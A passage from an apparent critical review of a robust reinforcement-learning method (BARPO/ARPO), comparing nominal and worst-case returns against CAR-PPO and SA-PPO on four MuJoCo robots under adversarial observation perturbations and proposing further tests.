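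Guidance alone also recovered most of ARPO's lost nominal return. On HalfCheetah, it raised the nominal return from 1,412 to 4,997 and left the worst-case return almost unchanged, so ARPO's 72% loss of nominal return had not improved robustness there. Both returns rose on Hopper and Walker2d. The worst-case return fell only on Ant, from 1,648 to 1,185.

Compared with BARPO alone, combining guidance with the KL adversary raised nominal return on all four robots but lowered worst-case return by 22% on Walker2d and 5% on HalfCheetah.

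The weight $\kappa$ shifts the balance further. The next table gives nominal and worst-case returns for BARPO with guidance.

| Robot | $\kappa=0.1$ | $\kappa=0.3$ | $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,151 / 959 | 3,684 / 1,340 | 3,636 / 1,083 |
| Walker2d | 4,672 / 1,615 | 4,732 / 2,669 | 4,401 / 3,254 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,133 / 749 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 3,843 / 3,436 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 439 | 5,557 / 1,413 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

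(The 2,669 for Walker2d is 2,699 in the main results.)

On HalfCheetah and Ant, a larger $\kappa$ lowers the nominal return and raises the worst-case return, as expected if the two had to conflict. On HalfCheetah the method seems to cause this conflict, because CAR-PPO earned a nominal return of 5,053 and a worst-case return of 4,860 in the earlier experiments. On Ant the pattern also holds across methods. In these experiments, CAR-PPO had a higher worst-case return than SA-PPO (3,099 versus 2,355) but a lower nominal return (5,029 versus 5,367). Ant is the robot where robustness most plausibly requires giving up nominal return, although better training could still produce an agent that does well on both.

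### What else could explain the gap

Li and colleagues describe BAR-PPO's worst-case returns as significantly above all baselines, but neither their main comparison nor their appendices include CAR-PPO, even though five of the eight authors had helped to develop it. CAR-PPO had scored higher than BAR-PPO on every robot, under the same six attacks and perturbation sizes. Its worst-case return was 4,303 on Walker2d, compared with 2,699 for BAR-PPO, and 4,860 on HalfCheetah, compared with 3,181.

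The omission also matters for the explanation, because CAR-PPO resembles guided ARPO. Both add a term to PPO's objective that evaluates each update at the nearby observation where it does worst. CAR-PPO differs mainly in giving more weight to the worst steps, and its setting on HalfCheetah may have made the weights almost equal. Yet guided ARPO's worst-case return there was only 1,086. If searching for the worst observation were enough to make training get stuck, CAR-PPO should have done badly too. The difference may come from tuning or from variation between training runs. BARPO becomes more like ordinary PPO as $\kappa$ shrinks, but on Hopper its nominal return at $\kappa=0.1$ was still well below PPO's, which suggests that such variation is large.

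ARPO's adversary in the experiments also differs from the one in the theory. The convergence theorem assumes the agent is attacked while it collects experience, but the practical algorithm collects experience without attacks and estimates advantages from that experience. Its adversary therefore can't plan attacks that lead the agent into a bad position later.

In another respect, the practical adversary is too strong. For each recorded step, it searches for the observation that makes the update worst for the action the agent happened to take. A real adversary has to choose the observation before the agent draws its action, so it can't choose a different one for each possible action. The average of these separate minimums is at most the minimum of the average, and can be far below it, so ARPO may train against attacks that nobody could carry out. The KL adversary compares whole action distributions,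 so it doesn't have this advantage. The practical adversary's extra strength can't fully explain ARPO's low returns either, because CAR-PPO's search has the same flaw.

Li and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the bilevel structure from that of the KL measure by comparing BARPO with a method that uses the KL measure as a penalty. Their results for that method are SA-PPO's from the main comparison, so the test adds no new training runs. The comparison is still informative because both methods look for observations that change the agent's behaviour, but SA-PPO then penalises the change, while BARPO trains the agent to act well on those observations. BARPO's worst-case return was more than twice SA-PPO's on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. This fits the earlier explanation of CAR-DQN's advantage over SA-DQN, that a penalty on changing actions can preserve a mistake. That explanation does not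 depend on a theory about valleys.

They also varied the number and size of the steps in BARPO's search and found no consistent effect on its returns. They don't report a similar test for ARPO, or how large the gradient was when training ended. An ARPO agent with a low return may therefore have reached a first-order stationary policy, or it may still have been improving slowly when training stopped.

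Restarting ARPO from a finished BARPO agent would test the landscape explanation more directly. ARPO should keep that agent's high returns if the problem is poor starting regions, and lose them if the problem is ARPO's updates. Replacing ARPO's adversary with the KL adversary changes both the adversary's strength and its objective, so a separate test is needed to show whether strength causes the loss. That test would keep ARPO's own adversary and vary only the size of the perturbations it may use.
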